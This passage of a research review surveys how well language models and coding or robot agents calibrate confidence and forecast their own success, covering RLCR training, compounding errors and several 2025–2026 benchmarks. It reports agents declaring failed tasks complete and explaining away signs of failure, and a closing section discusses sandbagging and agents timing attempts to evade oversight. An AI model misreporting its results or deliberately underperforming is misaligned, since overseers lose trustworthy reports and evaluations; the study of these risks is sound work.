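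4. A program compares the answer with the correct one and sets *a* = 1 if they match and *a* = 0 if not.
5. The model receives the reward *a* − (*q* − *a*)², and training makes high-reward responses more likely.

The first term is the usual reward for a right answer, and the second is the squared error that the Brier score averages. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

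A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that it wouldn't pay. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The middle term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. The average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.49 if the model reports 70% confidence, but 0.40 if it reports 100%.

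The choice of the Brier score matters because the logarithmic penalty that classifiers train on can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.31 on average even if the model correctly stated 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

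| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the usual reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA but made the model's stated confidence useless. Its accuracy was 63%, its ECE 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, the scores a model would get by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. RLCR achieved almost the same accuracy with nearly perfect calibration. On the other datasets, its calibration error was half that of the usual reward, and its confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

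Both the reward and the written analysis improved calibration, but the reward had the larger effect. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the conventionally trained model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's advantage was less clear when the training was on maths. It cut the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to predict errors reached the same ECE and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR was better calibrated than the separate model, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.33. A version of RLCR that first learned from sample analyses had an even lower ECE on those subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, against 50.9% for plain RLCR.

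An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. However, this was one small model from 2025. The larger model in CALIBER stayed well calibrated on science questions after training on maths alone, so the error isn't a fixed limit of the approach.

RLCR also doesn't teach a model to say that it doesn't know. The average reward *p*² is never below zero, so the model always does at least as well by answering as by declining to answer, even when it reports only 5% confidence. Somebody still has to choose a confidence threshold and replace the answers that fall below it with a refusal.

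## Whether AI agents can predict their own success

A language model answering a question only has to judge a single reply, while an agent has to judge its chance of success at several stages of a task. For example, if a developer asks an agent to add refunds to a booking program, the agent needs to predict whether it will succeed before it starts, so that the developer can decide whether to hand over the task. While it works, it needs to detect when an edit has broken something and lower its forecast. When it stops, it needs to check whether refunds work. The forecast covers files the agent hasn't opened and actions it hasn't taken, and each action changes the program that later actions depend on.

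### How small errors compound

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99.9%** | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| **99%** | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| **95%** | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task will succeed about 61% of the time, but an agent that judged the task by how safe each step looked might forecast 99%. Multiplying the step probabilities together helps only if the estimate for each step is very accurate. For a 200-step task, an agent that estimated its reliability per step at 99.5% when it was really 99% would forecast a 37% chance of success, nearly three times the true figure of 13%.

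The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they can repair their mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of its steps but finds and fixes four in five of them, only 0.2% of its steps leave an unfixed mistake, and its chance of finishing 200 steps rises from 13% to 67%. Noticing failures therefore helps an agent succeed more often, as well as predict its success more accurately.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured compounding in ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent received each request in a new conversation, continued from the code it had already written, and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests. At that rate, the formula predicts that 36%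 of chains would have no faults, and 39% had none. Another 12% had a fault but ended with a working program.

The match is partly luck, because the failures weren't independent. Some chains were easy for all ten agents, and all ten failed on others. A request also failed about twice as often when it built on broken code. Harder stretches of a project explain part of that increase, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code.

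The agents typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models to judge finished code, half of which was wrong, the models' judgments were right 53% of the time. The Claude models accepted most of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code.

### Forecasts before starting, and what failure teaches

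In three experiments for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their own success. Cuadron and Gupta did not ask their agents for such forecasts.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it, after a warning that failure would have very serious consequences. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at this, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

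In the next experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and results stayed in view, and the researchers told the model in the instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

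The models responded very differently to experience over 512 such sequences. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% even after a run of contracts of which they could solve only half.

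The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ability to tell which tasks they could solve improved only slightly. An agent that accepts every contract gains nothing from this ability. If the same agent, with the same ability, becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 dollars per contract offered.

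### Reasonable decisions from inflated numbers

A model could lose money on these contracts because its forecasts are wrong or because it ignores them. An error costs as much as a success earns, so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept a contract whenever it forecasts a chance of success above 50%. If it forecasts 80% for tasks it solves half the time, it expects to earn 60 cents per contract but breaks even on average.

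Barkan and colleagues found that the forecasts were the problem. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time and looked for the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off *q*, accepting and declining should be equally good, so if *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars,

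*q* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *q*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

For example, with a cut-off of 75% at zero dollars, losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. The curves rose with wealth for every model, as they should for a rational agent, and all the models appeared averse to risk.

The consistent cut-offs are good evidence that decisions followed the stated forecasts, but the curves add little to this. Any cut-off between 0% and 100% produces a curve that rises with wealth, and one above 50% looks like risk aversion even if the model had instead learned to discount its own inflated forecasts. The models also wrote the forecast and then the decision in the same reply, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree.

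### Forecasts during the work

For their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software problems, with up to 70 actions per problem. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a problem. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures. Their confidence then rose gradually on the problems they failed, until the estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

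Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three stronger models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of the same model made the estimates. It could read the project but not run any code. Before the work, it saw only the task. Afterwards, it saw the proposed change and estimated whether it was correct, either in an ordinary review or after being told to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

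| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's reviewer estimated a 77% success rate for work that succeeded 22% of the time, and its estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures. All three models distinguished them slightly better before starting the work than in the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The differences could also be due to chance, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes.

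The models also estimated their chances of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the falling average did not show that it was recognising its failures. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

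Looking for bugs lowered overconfidence in every model, sometimes because the model found a real bug. For example, one code change added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetched. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results and gave it 25%, and the change did fail.

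For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates about equally on good work (11 points) and bad work (12 points), so developers could recalibrate them just as well by subtracting a constant. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good work and 18 on bad work, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad work suggest that the search found real faults, but the difference between good and bad work was not statistically significant for either model.

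Even the bug-hunting estimates had worse (higher) Brier scores than a forecast that used only each model's overall success rate for every task. The bug-hunting estimates scored 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the success-rate forecast would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Both studies scored forecasts across many tasks with one attempt at each, so an agent could do well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two software tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecast based only on the task, and not on what the agent does, could give every attempt at the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard one 90%.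 Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task, where every attempt gets the same forecast.

*Failure Without Warning* analysed large collections of repeated attempts and found that more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. When it compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early warnings had an AUROC between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.55. This held for predictors that read the agent's actions and for probes of its internal activations. The signal was stronger for weaker agents and grew stronger later in an attempt, when stopping the attempt would save less.

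*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar gap in the agents' own confidence. Two small Qwen models worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation. In the first few steps, their confidence separated tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both models. For separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 for one model and 0.46 for the other.

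An agent's ability to recognise hard tasks helps people decide which tasks to give it or which to give to a stronger model, but not whether to interrupt an attempt under way. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated both uses with a fixed computing budget. Dividing the budget between tasks according to difficulty worked better than stopping unpromising attempts. Stopping early helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, since a poor monitor also stops many attempts that would have succeeded.

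### Predictors trained on other agents' records

If agents are poor judges of their own work, an outside program could learn to predict their success from records of past attempts. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested whether such a program stays calibrated on an agent it has never seen, using records of ten models attempting the same 500 software tasks. The predictor read the agent's actions and the computer's responses up to a given point, and ended the attempt once it assigned a probability of at least 95% to either success or failure. Cao trained it on nine models' attempts and applied it to the tenth's, repeating this until each model had been left out once.

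The predictor reached a decision in 2,822 of 4,989 attempts. Of 2,465 predicted successes, 5% were wrong, as expected at 95% confidence. Of 357 predicted failures, 15% were wrong. Predictions of success were much less reliable for one model, GPT-5-mini, where the predictor was about 97% confident but right only 78% of the time.

Part of the error arose because the agents had different success rates. A predictor trained mostly on strong agents tends to expect success from a weak one. Cao corrected for this using the new agent's true success rate, which reduced average overconfidence about failures from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A developer couldn't make this correction before knowing the new agent's success rate.

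After the correction, Cao still found errors in two cases: predicted successes for GPT-5-mini (about 14 points too confident) and predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 11 points). Both errors remained when Cao changed the training agents, the sample of tasks and the confidence threshold. But such errors were not widespread. When one predictor judged two unseen agents, its calibration errors typically differed between them by only 2 points for successes and 4 for failures.

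The predictor therefore stayed calibrated for most new agents in this collection, but the averages didn't show which agents would be exceptions. A second set of tasks, run in a command-line terminal, didn't settle whether the same two exceptions would recur. On those tasks, the predictor made no confident forecasts of success for GPT-5-mini. For Opus 4.6, it was 6 points too confident over 45 predicted failures, but the margin of error included zero.

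### Agents from the second half of 2026

The models that Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested are now about a year old or older, and Cao's records also come from older models. These overconfidence figures can't be applied to the agents of late 2026, which complete far longer tasks. Newer tests measure somewhat different things.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though not the strongest from each company. The models controlled a simulated person through 100 household tasks, from waving to mopping up a stain and then sitting down. Before starting, they generally forecast near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and their final assessments were more accurate than their first, but they still generally overestimated what they had achieved.

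The AUROC of the initial forecasts ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, well above the figures for the 2025 coding agents. The higher scores may not reflect progress, because waving and mopping differ in difficulty much more obviously than two software repairs do.

The simulator sometimes undid the agent's work, and the models often missed it. In one case, the agent dropped its bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent was as hungry as before. The model reported progress with 88% confidence. When models wrongly reported progress and revised their forecast of the final result, the forecast became more optimistic and less accurate.

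Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes they notice. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave robot-controlling agents 40 tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns the unusual way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt half the time, and in 87% of those successes it had made an error and repaired it. But when the signs of failure were subtle, agents often noticed something odd, explained it away and claimed success.

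Agents still declare many failed tasks complete. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of professional engineering work, classified 3,366 failed attempts. The agent declared the task complete in 49% of them and declared failure in only 5%. In most of the rest, it ran out of turns. In its 167 failures on the main test, Claude Opus 5 declared the task complete 124 times and declared failure twice.

Agents can be pessimistic about how long their work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks. Most forecasts were too long, including 66% of GPT-6 Astra's, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. A correction that assumes agents are optimistic about everything would make these time forecasts worse.

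### What better self-assessment would allow

An agent that could accurately forecast its own success could decline a task it was likely to fail, or ask a person before taking a risky step. Current instructions to "ask if unsure" depend on the agent being unsure when it is likely to fail. An agent whose forecasts of success averaged 99%, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, would almost never ask, even if it were willing to.

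The same ability could help an agent do harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that failed actions often expose an attacker, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more useful to someone misusing it. The ability could also help an agent that pursues its own aims against its developers' wishes, for instance by evading oversight or acquiring resources, because it could wait for attempts likely to succeed.

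Barkan and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Overconfidence makes it harder to hit a target score. A model that aims for 60% and believes it could get 90% would deliberately fail a third of the questions. If its real ability is 60%, it ends up with about 40%, and a score so far below expectations might draw attention. They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but that calibration could improve quickly.

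Overconfidence is still a poor safeguard against these risks, because it causes ordinary failures every day and its protection would disappear as models improved. Developers can also get some of the benefit of better foresight by using outside checks instead. When Cuadron and Gupta told their agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Rare false alarms did little harm. Wrongly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered that share by at most two percentage points. But a check after the work can't help with an action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so the agent has to stop before taking it.
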